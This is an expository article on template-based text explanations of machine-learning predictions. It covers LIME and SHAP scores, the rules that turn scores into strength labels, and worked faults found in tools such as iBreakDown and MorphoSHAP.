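# Template-based explanations of model predictions: how feature influence is put into words, and whether the words are true to the model

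## What is a template-based explanation of a prediction?

A template-based explanation is a short text about one prediction by a machine-learning model. A program writes it by filling in the blanks in fixed sentences. The text names the inputs that pushed the prediction one way or the other and indicates how strongly each did. These explanations are usually used for models whose workings people can't read directly, such as neural networks. Researchers often test them on credit decisions, where most people can imagine wanting a reason.

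Forrest, Sripada and colleagues (2018), in *Towards making NLG a voice for interpretable Machine Learning*, generated a template-based explanation for an applicant whom a model had refused credit. According to the text, the largest contribution came from the applicant's current account, which was in debit and "produced 40% of the whole decision". Two other variables were "important": the applicant had no known assets and less than 100 in savings. Six more were "minor influences", some towards refusing credit and some towards giving it. In total, 81% of the influence pointed to refusal and 19% to credit.

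To produce these sentences, Forrest and colleagues first trained a neural network on the German credit dataset, a public collection of anonymised loan records. The network classified about 74% of cases correctly. They then ran LIME, a method for scoring inputs, on this one applicant, and it returned nine signed numbers. A program ranked the numbers and put them into sentences for a reader. The researchers chose an applicant whom the dataset records as a good risk because people most want an explanation when they believe the refusal is wrong.

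| Feature | Applicant's value | Score | Wording in the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current account | in debit | −0.409 | greatest contribution |
| Assets | none known | −0.164 | important |
| Savings account | less than 100 | −0.152 | important |
| Housing | free | +0.089 | minor |
| Duration | 24 | −0.077 | minor |
| Credit history | delayed payments | +0.061 | minor |
| Other credit | none | +0.040 | minor |
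| Credit value | 4,870 | −0.034 | minor |
| Purpose | new car | +0.008 | minor |

Each percentage is one score's share of the total for this table. The nine scores add up to 1.033 when their signs are ignored, and 0.409 is 40% of that. So "40% of the whole decision" does not mean that the debit moved the chance of refusal by 40 percentage points.

A *feature* is one input to a model, such as a line on the loan application or a word in a review that a model classifies. An *attribution score* is a signed number showing how much a feature pushed one prediction up or down, and an *attribution method* is a procedure for computing these scores. The sign depends on which outcome the designers count as up. In the table, a negative score means the feature pushed towards refusal. *On the Importance and Evaluation of Narrativity in Natural Language AI Explanations* (Cedro and Martens, 2026) gives a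 credit example in which a loan amount of 3,632 euros has a score of +0.13, where the plus sign means a push towards bad credit risk. A *template* is a fixed sentence with blanks. One template in the loan text has blanks for the top feature's name, its value, its percentage and the outcome it pushed towards. The *baseline* is the reference input, or the average prediction, against which a method measures contributions.

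### LIME: a straight line near one case

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations). A model may be too complex to summarise as a whole but still behave almost linearly near one case. LIME is a method for finding that linear behaviour.

It first makes many altered copies of the case. If the case is a text, it deletes words at random. It runs the model on every copy and records the predictions. Each copy gets a weight, large if the copy resembles the original and small if it does not. Finally LIME fits a simple linear model to the predictions by minimising

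$$\sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z) - g(z')\bigr)^2 .$$

Here $f$ is the model, $g$ is the linear stand-in, $x$ is the original case, and $z$ is an altered copy of $x$. The list $z'$ uses ones and zeros to record which parts of $x$ the copy kept, and $\pi_x(z)$ is the weight for the copy's closeness to $x$. A cap on the number of features keeps $g$ short enough to read. The coefficients of $g$ are the attribution scores.

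LIME needs only a model's predictions, so it works on any classifier. It can also reveal when a classifier relies on irrelevant words. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to separate posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, and it reached 94% accuracy on held-out data. LIME gave high scores to "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class.

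Ribeiro and colleagues require $g$ to have *local fidelity*, meaning that it must match the model near the case but may be quite wrong elsewhere. They concede that if the model bends sharply even close to the case, there may be no short linear model that fits. Someone also has to choose the distance measure and the width of the neighbourhood. Because the copies are random, LIME can return different scores for the same case on different runs. *When Explanations Cannot Be Read* (Zia and Malik, 2026) mentions this instability as well documented.

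### SHAP: an average over all orders

SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) instead uses a rule that Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 for dividing the winnings of a cooperative game among its players. Lundberg and Lee (2017) applied this rule to model predictions in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, treating the features as the players and the prediction as the winnings.

If we know nothing about an applicant, the natural guess at the model's output is its average prediction. As we learn the applicant's features one at a time, each can change the guess, and once we know them all, the guess equals the actual prediction. The size of each change usually depends on the order in which we learn the features. For example, a current account in debit may change the guess a lot if we learn about it first, but much less if we already know the applicant's savings. SHAP therefore averages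 the change from each feature over every possible order. The nine features in the loan case have 362,880 possible orders.

Many orders place the same set of features ahead of a given one, so the usual formula groups them:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

$N$ is the set of all $d$ features, and $S$ runs over every subset that leaves out feature $i$. The value $v(S)$ is the expected prediction when only the features in $S$ are known. The bracket is the change in the expected prediction when feature $i$ also becomes known, and the fraction is the probability that exactly the members of $S$ come before $i$ in a random ordering of the features. The result $\phi_i$ is the attribution score of feature $i$.

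Since the steps in every order lead from the average prediction to the actual one, the averaged steps do too:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{d} \phi_i = f(x) - \mathbb{E}[f(X)]$$

Chromik's example in *Making SHAP Rap* is a prediction of 75% where the average prediction is 50%. SHAP divides the difference of 25 percentage points among the features, so that their scores add up to it. Lundberg and Lee call this property *local accuracy*. They proved that Shapley's rule is the only additive rule that has this property and meets two further conditions. A missing feature must get a score of zero, and a feature's score must not fall if the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much as before, whatever the other features are. LIME with its usual settings does not meet all of these conditions. A template that uses phrases like "points added" and "points taken away" suggests that the points add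 up to the difference exactly, which LIME does not guarantee.

The number of subsets doubles with each new feature, so exact calculation soon takes too much computation. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, put the practical limit at about 20 features. Software therefore samples orders, or uses shortcuts that work for particular kinds of model. Computing $v(S)$ also requires a choice about how to handle the unknown features, because most models cannot run with missing inputs. One option is to fill them in with values from other people, which can produce applicants who could not exist. Another is to average only over people who share the known values. Sarpong and Commey point out that these options agree only when the features are independent, which income and savings, for example, are not.

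The choice of baseline can change the scores. Sarpong and Commey use a toy model that multiplies two features, $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1 x_2$, and the case $(1, 1)$, where the prediction is 1. If the baseline is $(0, 0)$, switching the first feature to 1 changes nothing, and switching the second raises the product from 0 to 1, so each feature scores ½ when averaged over the two possible orders. If the baseline is $(1, 0)$, $x_1$ already has its final value and scores 0, while $x_2$ scores 1. A program filling templates would therefore report two equal influences under the first baseline and a single influence under the second, for the same model and the same prediction. Both reports are right relative to their baselines. The refused applicant's text does not mention a baseline, so its reader cannot tell what comparison made the debit count against them.

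### From scores to sentences

The step from numbers to words has a compact definition in Feldhus, Hennig and colleagues (2023), in *Saliency Map Verbalization*. Their own material is film reviews and news items, but the notation fits a loan equally well. An attribution method $e$ takes the input $W$ and the model $m$ and returns scores $S$. A "verbalizer" $v$ takes the input and the scores and returns a text $S_V$:

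$$e(W, m) = S, \qquad v(W, S) = S_V$$

(This $v$ is a different function from the $v$ in Shapley's formula.) The verbalizer can be any function that sorts continuous scores into a few grades and puts them into words. It receives the applicant's values and the nine scores but not the model, so it can't recover anything about the model that the scores leave out.

People who call an explanation "faithful" may therefore mean one of two things. A text is *faithful to the scores* if it reports them correctly, which Feldhus and colleagues call "explainer-faithfulness". A text that names a word missing from the input, or presents a negative score as positive, is not faithful in this sense. A text is *faithful to the model* if it correctly describes what the prediction depends on, which requires good scores as well as a correct report of them. Feldhus and colleagues treat the quality of the scores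 as separate from verbalization, so their description of their templates as "faithful by design" applies only to the first sense.

The refused loan illustrates the difference. Its text lists delayed payments in the applicant's credit history as a minor influence *towards giving credit*. That is faithful to the scores, since LIME returned +0.061, but it is odd for a lender's model to count delayed payments in an applicant's favour. The network may have learned such a pattern from its old data, or the linear fit may have been inaccurate near this applicant. The sentence would be the same in both cases, so checking it against the table cannot settle which is true.

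There is a further quantity that readers easily mistake for the score. *Sensitivity* is how much the prediction changes when one feature changes by a stated amount and the others stay fixed:

$$f(x_1, \dots, x_i + \delta, \dots, x_d) - f(x_1, \dots, x_d)$$

An attribution score measures a feature's contribution to a prediction relative to a baseline, whereas sensitivity describes how a specified change to the present case would affect the prediction. The two can differ even in a linear model, where the SHAP score depends on how far the applicant's value is from the average and the sensitivity does not. Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues (2022) observe in *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text* that people often read a high score causally, as if changing that part of the input would change the model's behaviour the most. An applicant who wants to know what to do before applying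 again needs information about sensitivity.

### Why words, and where the method comes from

Attribution software normally draws charts, and designers turned to text largely because people misread them. Chromik cites a study in which even machine-learning experts misunderstood SHAP's plots, and therefore added template sentences that appear when the user points at part of a chart. Schuff and colleagues showed crowdworkers sentences with each word coloured by its score, and found that a word's length affected how important it seemed to them. Bar charts removed this effect, so the result counts against coloured text more than against charts in general. Zia and Malik report a more basic failure in default charts for Urdu, Arabic, Hebrew and Persian, where text-recognition software misread between 82% and 98% of the characters in the feature labels, although the scores were valid. Their main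 remedy is to draw the charts better, but they also put the scores into short texts, which they have not yet evaluated.

Reiter (2019) makes a more general argument for words in *Natural Language Generation Challenges for Explainable AI*. People think in qualitative terms, so a phrase like "minor amount" is easier to understand than a decimal. Reiter found that phrase in an oil company's report on a well, written for engineers who knew what counted as minor. Other readers may misunderstand a vague term, and Reiter lists the control of vague language as an open problem. Templates at least let designers fix the vocabulary in advance. Cedro and Martens describe them as controllable but rigid, and prone to unnatural text.

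The technique is older than LIME and SHAP. Researchers in natural language generation, the study of how programs produce text from data, had already built systems that helped people write business letters and weather reports, as Reiter recounts in *Building Natural Language Generation Systems*. In the classic design, the program first chooses and orders the content, then plans the sentences by grouping facts and picking words, and finally realises the sentences by getting the grammar and punctuation right. The simplest template programs skip the planning and insert names and numbers into prewritten sentences.

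Forrest and colleagues kept the stages of the pipeline in Reiter and Dale's *Building applied natural language generation systems*. They included all nine features so that the text would contain the same information as the table. Their templates gave the current account its own sentence, put assets and savings together in another, and divided the six small scores into two sentences by direction. The SimpleNLG software library handled the grammar. They added the strength labels during planning, which required a rule to separate "important" features, such as savings with 15% of the total score, from "minor" ones, such as housing with 9%.

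## How does a program choose what to say and how strongly to say it?

Forrest and colleagues print both the nine scores and the finished paragraph, so a reader can retrace most of the steps between them and see where the designers had a choice. They do not, however, state the rule that separated "important" features from "minor" ones.

### From nine scores to one paragraph

The program begins by turning scores into percentages, and for that it needs a total to divide by. Forrest and colleagues use 1.033, the sum of the nine scores without their signs. If $\phi_i$ is the score of feature $i$, its share is

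$$s_i = \frac{|\phi_i|}{\sum_j |\phi_j|}$$

The five scores that point to refusal add up to 0.836, or 81.0% of the total. The four that point to credit add up to 0.197, or 19.0%.

The nine signed scores add up to −0.639, the net push towards refusal. Dividing by this total instead would have put the debit at 64% of the decision rather than 40%. The 64% figure is about as easy to defend, because the features in the applicant's favour cancelled part of the push towards refusal. But the five features against the applicant would then add up to 131%, which is hard to put in a sentence.

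The split of 81% to 19% doesn't show how close the decision was, because the paragraph leaves out the baseline, which is a constant term in LIME's linear model. If the baseline is well on the side of approval and the features' combined influence is small, the applicant can still get the loan even when 81% of that influence is towards refusal.

Next the program sorts the features by the size of their scores and groups them into sentences. Assets and savings both have negative scores, so they can share a sentence that states their direction once. If one score had been positive, the program would have needed two sentences or a different template.

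Because the six minor features are grouped by direction, they are not listed in order of size. Housing has the fourth-largest score but comes after credit value, which has the eighth-largest. Readers who assume that earlier features have larger scores will rank housing too low, and they can't use percentages to correct this because only the debit has one. Housing and the purpose of the loan are both called "minor", although the score for housing is nearly twelve times as large.

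Filling in the blanks can also change the content slightly. The table of scores lists the applicant's assets as "none known", but the paragraph lists them as "none", which is a stronger claim.

### Leaving features out

Forrest and colleagues concluded that nine features had overloaded their readers, and they recommend naming only the important causes of a decision. A program then needs a rule for where to stop, and leaving features out can mislead readers. In the loan case, the three largest scores all point to refusal, while the six minor features make up 30% of the total and include everything in the applicant's favour. A text about only the top three would make the case look one-sided.

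SAP's *Prediction Explanations*, the documentation for a forecasting tool called Smart Predict, describes a way to shorten the list without losing the total. The tool gives at most ten explanations for a prediction. If the model uses more than ten features, the tool adds up the smallest positive scores under "Positive Others" and the smallest negative ones under "Negative Others". Readers can still see the combined effect of these small influences, which can be large.

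The need to select is much greater when a case has a thousand or more scores. Pourghasem's (2025) master's thesis at Leiden University, *Generating Natural Language Explanations for Deep Time Series Classification Models*, explains models that recognise activities such as walking, sitting and lying down from the motion sensors of a phone worn at the waist. Each case consists of nine signals at 128 moments, so it has 1,152 attribution scores.

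Pourghasem sorts the scores into strong, moderate and no influence, then uses separate templates for non-experts and experts. The non-expert template lists at most three signals, with at most three moments for each, and gives only the direction of each influence. To rank the signals, the program counts their strong and moderate moments, giving more weight to the strong ones. It skips any signal without a strong moment. The expert template lists every strong moment and up to five moments for each moderately influential signal. It also gives the scores and the name of the attribution method, and ends with a statement that everything else had minimal influence.

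Limiting the number of features does not guarantee that the named features matter. When Pourghasem instructed a language model to list the three most influential points, it listed three even when every score was close to zero. A template with three compulsory blanks would have the same fault, so the thesis has alternative templates for cases in which no score is high enough. The expert version reports that nothing reached the thresholds and suggests that the model did not rely on any specific part of the input. The non-expert version omits the thresholds and states without hedging that the decision "was not based on any specific feature or time step".

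One of Pourghasem's datasets shows that this is too strong. It contains artificial signals in three channels. A case belongs to class 1 if a spike occurs in the first channel and to class 0 otherwise. A classifier that is right almost every time must depend on the first channel in both classes. But when there is no spike, the scores are all near zero, and the non-expert template would produce a statement that no feature mattered.

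Rossberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2026), in *Integrating Feature Understandability into Feature Selection for Human-Centred Tabular Explanations*, selected the features before training the model. They used two datasets, one about a telephone company's customers and one about smokers, and asked people how understandable each feature was. From each dataset they kept five features that were both informative and easy to understand, out of 19 in the first and 24 in the second, and trained a model on only those five. A short text can then cover everything the model uses. The model loses any information that the other features would have added, but Rossberg and colleagues found that this reduced accuracy only slightly.

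### Order and direction

Sorting features by the size of their scores can put a misleading one first. Cedro and Martens print a plain template text for an applicant whom a model rates as a good credit risk. The text begins with the "most important feature", the loan amount, whose score of +0.13 was a push towards *bad* risk. It was the only feature that counted against the prediction. The applicant's age, the main reason for the good rating, comes second with −0.12. Readers also can't tell from the words "most important" and "second most important" that the two scores are almost the same size.

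Rossberg and colleagues use a method that avoids the problem. Their program splits the features into those that raised the predicted outcome and those that lowered it. It states the prediction, gives the supporting features as reasons in order of influence, and adds the opposing features as a caveat. In the credit example, age would come first and the loan amount would move to the end.

This recipe has no strength labels. For a numerical feature, the program instead adds whether the value is above or below average. That describes the customer but doesn't show how much the feature mattered, because a value far above average can still have a tiny score. A reader could easily mistake "well above average" for a statement about influence.

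*MorphoSHAP* (Prabhakaran, Rocchi and Franchi, 2026) combines a similar order with a strength label. It explains image classifiers by scoring the shapes in a picture, such as a small circle or a large elongated structure. Its template describes the prediction as "mainly supported by" the shapes with the largest positive scores, then names a shape that "provides negative evidence".

Biran and McKeown (2017), in *Human-Centric Justification of Machine Learning Predictions*, leave part of the order and wording to chance. Their program predicts whether a share price will rise or fall. It states the prediction first, then draws the next message at random, using probabilities from a statistical model of how sentences follow one another. Each kind of message has five templates with the same meaning. The program omits linking phrases such as "In addition" half the time, and each use of a phrase halves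 its chance of appearing again. The text is less monotonous than a list, but a feature's position no longer shows how large its influence is, so the wording has to show it.

### Rules for strength labels

A program that prints "The prediction was primarily influenced by income and trivially affected by age" needs a rule that turns the score for income into "primarily" and the score for age into "trivially".

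A **rank rule**, the simplest kind, gives "primarily" to the feature with the largest score. It can be applied without knowing what the scores mean, but it ignores how far apart they are, as with 0.13 and 0.12 in the credit example. The wording of Forrest and colleagues fits a rank rule, since it describes one greatest contribution, two important variables, and the rest as minor. It also fits a cut-off anywhere between 8.6% and 14.7% of the total, which could produce different wording for another applicant.

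**Share of the total.** *XEMP qualitative strength*, a documentation page from the machine-learning software company DataRobot, gives a complete rule of this kind. For each case, the software divides every score by the sum of the ten largest, ignoring signs. It then prints three plus or minus signs for a strong influence, two for medium and one for weak.

The cut-offs depend on the number of features, $n$. When $n$ is between three and nine, a share above $2/n$ is strong and a share above $1/(2n)$ is medium. If all features contributed equally, each would have a share of $1/n$, so "strong" means more than twice an equal share and "medium" means more than half of one. With ten or more features, the cut-offs stay at 20% and 5%. At most four features can then be strong in the same case, because five shares above 20% would add up to more than 100%. For a share below 0.1%, the software prints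 greyed-out signs to mark the effect as trivial.

Shares also depend on how the designers divided up the input. In the loan case, assets and savings have shares of 16% and 15%, so both are medium under DataRobot's cut-offs for nine features. If the lender had recorded them as one feature, wealth, with a score equal to the sum of theirs, its share would be 31%, which is strong in a model with eight features. Prabhakaran and colleagues make the same point about images, where attributing a prediction to pixels gives a different explanation from attributing it to shapes.

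**Ratio to the largest score.** Here the program divides each score by the biggest one in the case:

$$r_i = \frac{|\phi_i|}{\max_j |\phi_j|}$$

Assets get a ratio of 0.40, housing 0.22 and the purpose of the loan 0.02. Adding many small features to a model lowers every existing share but doesn't change these ratios, provided the existing scores stay the same. The drawback is that the largest score always gets a ratio of 1. If nine features contributed equally, all of them would be "primary", whereas under DataRobot's rule they would all be medium, with a share of 11% each.

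**Cumulative share.** Biran and McKeown find the smallest set of features that together hold more than 75% of the total, treating the positive and negative sides separately. They set the threshold for "high" halfway between the lowest value inside the set and the highest value outside it. The list of "high" features is therefore shorter when a few features dominate than when many have middling values.

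**Fixed cut-offs** only work if a score of a given size means the same thing in every case. SAP therefore converts contributions to a normalised "strength", which measures how far a contribution lies from the average contribution. A strength below 1 is small, from 1 to 3 is "meaningful", and from 3 upwards is strong. In SAP's example, a model gives an employee a 64% chance of leaving the company. The employee's age of 67 has a strong influence, at 6.83. The salary of 86,000 has a meaningful influence in the other direction, at −1.60, and a failed performance review has a small one, at 0.88. SAP warns that these figures do not translate into probabilities.

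The *ciu* package for the programming language R (Främling, 2025) applies fixed cut-offs to a different quantity. The package varies one feature while holding the others constant, and records the lowest and highest predictions. The difference between them, as a fraction of the output's full range, is the feature's "contextual importance". In a GitHub example about a passenger on the *Titanic*, varying one feature moves the model's output for "yes" between 0.050 and 0.758, so the importance is 0.708. Because contextual importance measures a range of possible predictions, it is closer to sensitivity than to an attribution score. It always lies between 0 and 1, which makes fixed cut-offs easier to justify.

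The default labels in *ciu.textual*, the package's function for writing text, change every 0.2, from "not important" through "slightly important" up to "extremely important". Any such scale can give different labels to nearly equal values. In the *Titanic* example, the passenger's class is "not important" at 0.198, while the number of parents and children aboard is "slightly important" at 0.224. The function prints the number next to the label, so readers can see how small the difference is. Users can replace both the limits and the words.

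A program could choose its wording by percentile, for example by calling the top third of the scores "strong". If it ranks only the scores within one case, the number of strong features is the same every time, however large or small the scores are, so "strong" only indicates rank. If it ranks the scores from many cases together, a single case may have many strong features or none.

Pourghasem grouped the scores with k-means, a standard method for finding groups in data, after trying and rejecting manual cut-offs and fixed percentiles. A single threshold marked too many points as influential in some cases and too few in others, and it had to be retuned for every dataset. Linear and exponential bins did not carry over well to new data either.

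The program first collects the absolute values of all scores, from every moment of every case in the test set. For the phone data, with 2,947 test cases, that makes about 3.4 million scores. K-means then looks for three centres, $c_1 < c_2 < c_3$, that keep the squared distance from each score $a$ to its nearest centre as small as possible in total:

$$\sum_{a} \min_{k} \bigl(|a| - c_k\bigr)^2$$

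The thresholds lie midway between neighbouring centres, at $(c_1+c_2)/2$ and $(c_2+c_3)/2$. Scores below the lower threshold count as no influence, those between the two as moderate, and those above the upper threshold as strong.

Clustering removes the retuning, though someone still has to decide on three groups. It only partly answers the complaint about fixed thresholds, because the same two thresholds apply to every case, and a case with unusually large scores will still have many strong points. But the thresholds now suit the data, which matters because a cut-off from one dataset and attribution method can be useless for another. On the artificial spike signals, for example, one threshold from the clusters was 1.126, more than the loan applicant's nine scores combined.

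### One applicant under four rules

The next table shows four rules applied to the refused applicant, all with the same three labels. The share rule uses DataRobot's cut-offs for nine features, 22.2% and 5.6%. The fixed rule uses the first two limits from *ciu.textual*, 0.2 and 0.4. The percentile rule divides the nine scores into thirds. The clustering rule uses k-means, which finds centres at 0.051, 0.158 and 0.409, and the thresholds are the midpoints between them, 0.105 and 0.284.

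| Feature | Size of score | Share of total | Label by share | Label by fixed cut-offs | Label by thirds | Label by clustering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current account | 0.409 | 39.6% | strong | strong | strong | strong |
| Assets | 0.164 | 15.9% | medium | weak | strong | medium |
| Savings account | 0.152 | 14.7% | medium | weak | strong | medium |
| Housing | 0.089 | 8.6% | medium | weak | medium | weak |
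| Duration | 0.077 | 7.5% | medium | weak | medium | weak |
| Credit history | 0.061 | 5.9% | medium | weak | medium | weak |
| Other credit | 0.040 | 3.8% | weak | weak | weak | weak |
| Credit value | 0.034 | 3.3% | weak | weak | weak | weak |
| Purpose | 0.008 | 0.7% | weak | weak | weak | weak |

Five of the nine features change label depending on the rule. Assets and savings can be strong, medium or weak, while housing, duration and credit history move between medium and weak. Clustering gives the same three groups as the paragraph by Forrest and colleagues, but this example only illustrates Pourghasem's method, which clusters the scores of a whole test set. Nine scores from one applicant cannot show what counts as a large score for other people.

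Some of the labels could easily change. The debit is strong under the fixed rule by a margin of 0.009, and another run of LIME might put it at 0.39, which would make it medium. The fixed limits also leave eight features at the bottom of the scale because they come from a package that measures something else.

Credit history, where delayed payments oddly counted in the applicant's favour, is only a minor influence in the paragraph by Forrest and colleagues. Measured by share of the total, it is a medium one, because 5.9% is just above the cut-off.

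Biran and McKeown's cumulative rule would go further. On the negative side, it would pick out the debit, assets and savings. On the positive side, it would rate both housing and delayed payments "high", because together they hold 76% of the influence towards credit, just over the required 75%. This too is only an illustration, because Biran and McKeown compute their threshold from a model's typical behaviour, not from one case. It still shows that a small score can dominate one side when a program grades each direction separately, since the positive side has only 19% of the total influence.

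### Strong for one person or strong for anyone

Imagine a second applicant whose nine scores are each a hundredth of the first applicant's. The debit now has a score of −0.004, and the net push is −0.006. If these were SHAP scores for a probability, the prediction would be 0.6 percentage points below the average. The debit still comes first, and its share is still 40%, because the factor of one hundred cancels:

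$$\frac{|c\,\phi_i|}{\sum_j |c\,\phi_j|} = \frac{|\phi_i|}{\sum_j |\phi_j|} \qquad (c > 0)$$

The same is true of rank, the ratio to the largest score, and percentiles or clusters within one case. With any of these rules, a program would use the same strength labels for both applicants. The "primary" influence on the second prediction is tiny because the prediction is almost average, which leaves hardly anything to explain. Housing, a weak influence on the first prediction at 0.089, is about twenty times as large as that "primary" influence.

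Other labels compare each score with a standard from outside the case. SAP's fixed cut-offs are meant to work this way, as are Pourghasem's thresholds, which come from the whole test set. If the thresholds suited the first applicant's scores, all of the second applicant's scores would fall into the lowest group.

The better kind of label depends on the reader. A rejected loan applicant probably wants to know what mattered most in their own case, which a relative label shows. An auditor might read thousands of explanations to find out how often age was a primary influence. With relative labels, the count would mix cases where age changed the prediction a lot with cases where it had almost no effect. Comparable labels suit the auditor better, but they can leave an applicant with an explanation in which every influence is labelled weak.

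A template could combine the two by first giving the distance between the prediction and the average, then using relative labels to divide up that distance. For models that predict an amount, SAP also provides each contribution in the units of the prediction, so a sentence can report that a feature added 10 dollars and doesn't need a strength label.

Biran and McKeown compare a feature with its own usual behaviour. For a linear model, they define a feature's *effect* on a prediction as its coefficient times its value in the present case. Its *importance* is the same coefficient times the feature's average value among training examples of the predicted class:

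$$\text{effect}_i = \theta_i x_i, \qquad \text{importance}_i = \theta_i \bar{x}_i$$

The program grades a feature's effect and its importance as high positive, low or high negative, and has a template for each combination. If both are high positive, the feature is "normal evidence". If the effect is high positive but the importance is low, the feature is "exceptional evidence", which may give the reader a reason to doubt the prediction or to take it more seriously. A feature that usually supports this outcome strongly but did little in this case is "missing evidence". The program gives it its own sentence, whereas a program that sorts features by the size of their scores would put it near the bottom and probably leave it out.

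## Is text from a template always true to the scores?

Feldhus and colleagues describe their templates as "faithful by design". Prabhakaran and colleagues describe the text from MorphoSHAP, their method for explaining image classifiers, as "strictly faithful" to the Shapley values because fixed rules, not a language model, produce it. Both claims are only about faithfulness to the scores.

The claims are nearly right about two kinds of error. A template program copies feature names from the table of scores, so it can't invent a feature, as language models sometimes do. It also chooses between "increases" and "decreases" by checking whether a score is above zero, so it won't flip a sign if the code is correct. But it can still leave out important scores, describe very unequal scores in the same words, or print a default sentence that no score supports.

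The text can even misrepresent the sign of a score when a program combines several scores before describing them. Feldhus and colleagues search a text for short phrases whose average score passes a threshold, which they set at 0.4 for film reviews. Suppose that three neighbouring words have scores of 0.9, −0.1 and 0.7. Their average is 0.5, so the phrase passes, and the template can present all three words as important for the prediction, although the middle one counted against it. Feldhus and colleagues prefer phrases because people find them easier to interpret than isolated words, and they accept that phrases capture less of the total attribution. They also let users adjust the search according to how faithful the text should be.

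A template's fixed wording can add claims that are not in the scores. Feldhus and colleagues vary their phrasing, describing a word as "salient" in some templates and writing that it "caused the model to predict this outcome" in others. The second is a causal claim, which an attribution score does not by itself establish.

### The describe() function in iBreakDown

iBreakDown is a package for the programming language R that scores features and can turn the scores into text. Izdebski, in *Tell Me a Story*, explains the design of the package's describe() function, which Izdebski developed. It follows the structure of a competitive debating speech: the introduction makes a claim about the prediction, the next part gives the evidence, and a summary covers whatever is left.

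The function starts by comparing the prediction, $p$, with the model's average prediction, $a$. The manual, *Model Agnostic Instance Level Variable Attributions* by Biecek, Gosiewska and colleagues (2023), lists four scenarios and gives a default threshold of 0.15. The source code shows how the function applies the threshold. It calculates

$$\frac{|p-a|}{a}$$

and if the result is above 0.15, the text describes the prediction as higher or lower than the average. These are the first two scenarios. Otherwise the text describes the prediction as close to the average, and the function runs another check to separate the other two. In one, strong influences cancel each other out. In the other, no influence is strong.

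For this check, the function compares the largest contribution in absolute value with $1.5\,|p-a|$. The idea is sound because if one feature contributed more than the whole distance between the prediction and the average, other features must have cancelled part of its effect.

iBreakDown's *Explanations in natural language*, a tutorial, applies the function to a model that predicts who survived the sinking of the *Titanic*. A 35-year-old man from the ship's victualling crew has a predicted survival probability of 0.151, and the average is 0.323. The distance of 0.172 is 53% of the average, so the text describes the prediction as lower than average. Anything between about 0.275 and 0.371 would have counted as close.

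The manual calls the first two scenarios "significantly" higher and lower, but the 0.15 cutoff is a percentage of the average and involves no statistical test. The cutoff also makes the wording depend on which outcome the designers choose to predict. A survival probability of 0.25 is 23% below the average, so the text would describe it as lower. If the same model predicted death instead, the passenger's probability would be 0.75 and the average 0.677. The difference would be only 11% of the average, so the text would describe the prediction as close to it.

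The code shown in iBreakDown's *Generates Textual Explanations for Predictive Models*, from a May 2021 build, contains several outright faults. The changelog of iBreakDown (2023) lists no later change to the function's wording. *iBreakDown*, the package page by Biecek, Gosiewska and colleagues, still lists version 2.1.2, from December 2023, as current.

When the average prediction is negative, the text would describe every prediction as close to the average. The code divides the distance from the average by the average without removing its sign, so the ratio is never positive and always falls below the cutoff of 0.15. Suppose a model forecasts winter temperatures with an average of −5 °C, and today's forecast is 15 °C. The distance is 20, and 20 divided by −5 is −4, so the text would describe 15 °C as close to the average. The examples in the package's documentation all have positive averages,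 so the evidence for this fault comes only from the code.

**Two scenarios with the same text.** The iBreakDown function distinguishes strong influences that cancel from influences that are all weak, but it uses the same sentences for both. In the tutorial, when the threshold is raised to 1, the text describes the crewman's prediction as "close to the average" but is otherwise unchanged. It still calls gender the most important variable, although none of his features is strong by the code's own check. The documentation has no printed example of strong influences that cancel, so this comparison also relies on the code.

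By default, iBreakDown's text doesn't give the contributions of the variables it names. For the crewman, it names only gender, then adds, "The contribution of all other variables is -0.008." The longer text that iBreakDown prints when the user asks for numbers shows that this statement is false.

| Variable | Contribution | Text with numbers | Default text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | −0.099 | named | named |
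| Country | −0.034 | named | missing |
| Age | −0.031 | named | missing |
| The rest together | −0.008 | given as a sum | given as "all other variables" |

The variables other than gender contribute −0.073, about nine times the printed figure. The four contributions in the table add up to −0.172, which is exactly the distance from the average. A reader of the default text, however, cannot account for country and age.

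A single command causes the fault. The code works out how many variables to name, normally three, and passes that number to `seq_along`, which counts the items in a list. The number 3 is a list with one item, so the program keeps only one variable. The command `seq_len` would have kept three. Separate code writes the closing sentence and correctly subtracts the top three.

In an early example in Izdebski's article, the default text names gender, fare and class, so the fault probably entered the code later. The fault also affects an older copy of the iBreakDown tutorial, where the text gives −0.022 for all other variables instead of the correct −0.082. The texts with numbers don't have this problem. On the iBreakDown reference page, for example, they name three variables and give the correct sum for the rest.

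The faults can combine. For example, two passengers could both have a predicted survival probability of 0.313, slightly below the average of 0.323. For the first, gender contributes −0.100 and class +0.090. For the second, gender contributes −0.006 and class −0.004. All other contributions are zero. Two large influences almost cancel in the first prediction, while nothing much influenced the second. The default text would be identical for both: a prediction close to the average, gender as the most important variable, and a contribution of zero from everything else.

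The text can also leave out the whole reason for a result. If the largest contribution is positive but several smaller negative ones together outweigh it, the text will give a below-average prediction and name only a variable that raised it.

An optional sentence about SHAP scores also seems to be faulty. By default, the package's shap() function averages each contribution over 25 random orders of the features, and the sentence is supposed to warn readers when a contribution varies widely between orders. Judging by the code, the warning can never appear, because the program writes the result of this check into a temporary copy of its table, which R then discards. In all five documented examples that use the option, the sentence instead describes the average contributions as "significant".

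Testing a few examples by hand would have exposed most of these problems. Templates have the advantage that the same scores always produce the same text and one correction fixes every future explanation, but someone must first compare the text with the scores to find the error.

### MorphoSHAP's text about shapes

MorphoSHAP's text can mislead even when the program works as intended. Prabhakaran and colleagues sort the scored shapes into categories such as circular, rectangular and complex. To write a sentence, the program adds up the scores in each category and drops every category whose total is not positive. It then names up to three of the remaining categories, starting with the largest total.

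In their example, complex shapes have a total of 0.42, rectangular shapes 0.18 and circular shapes 0.09. According to the text, all three "mainly" support the prediction, but the complex shapes provide 61% of this support and the circular ones only 13%. The only clue to this difference is the order of the list, and readers aren't told that the order matters.

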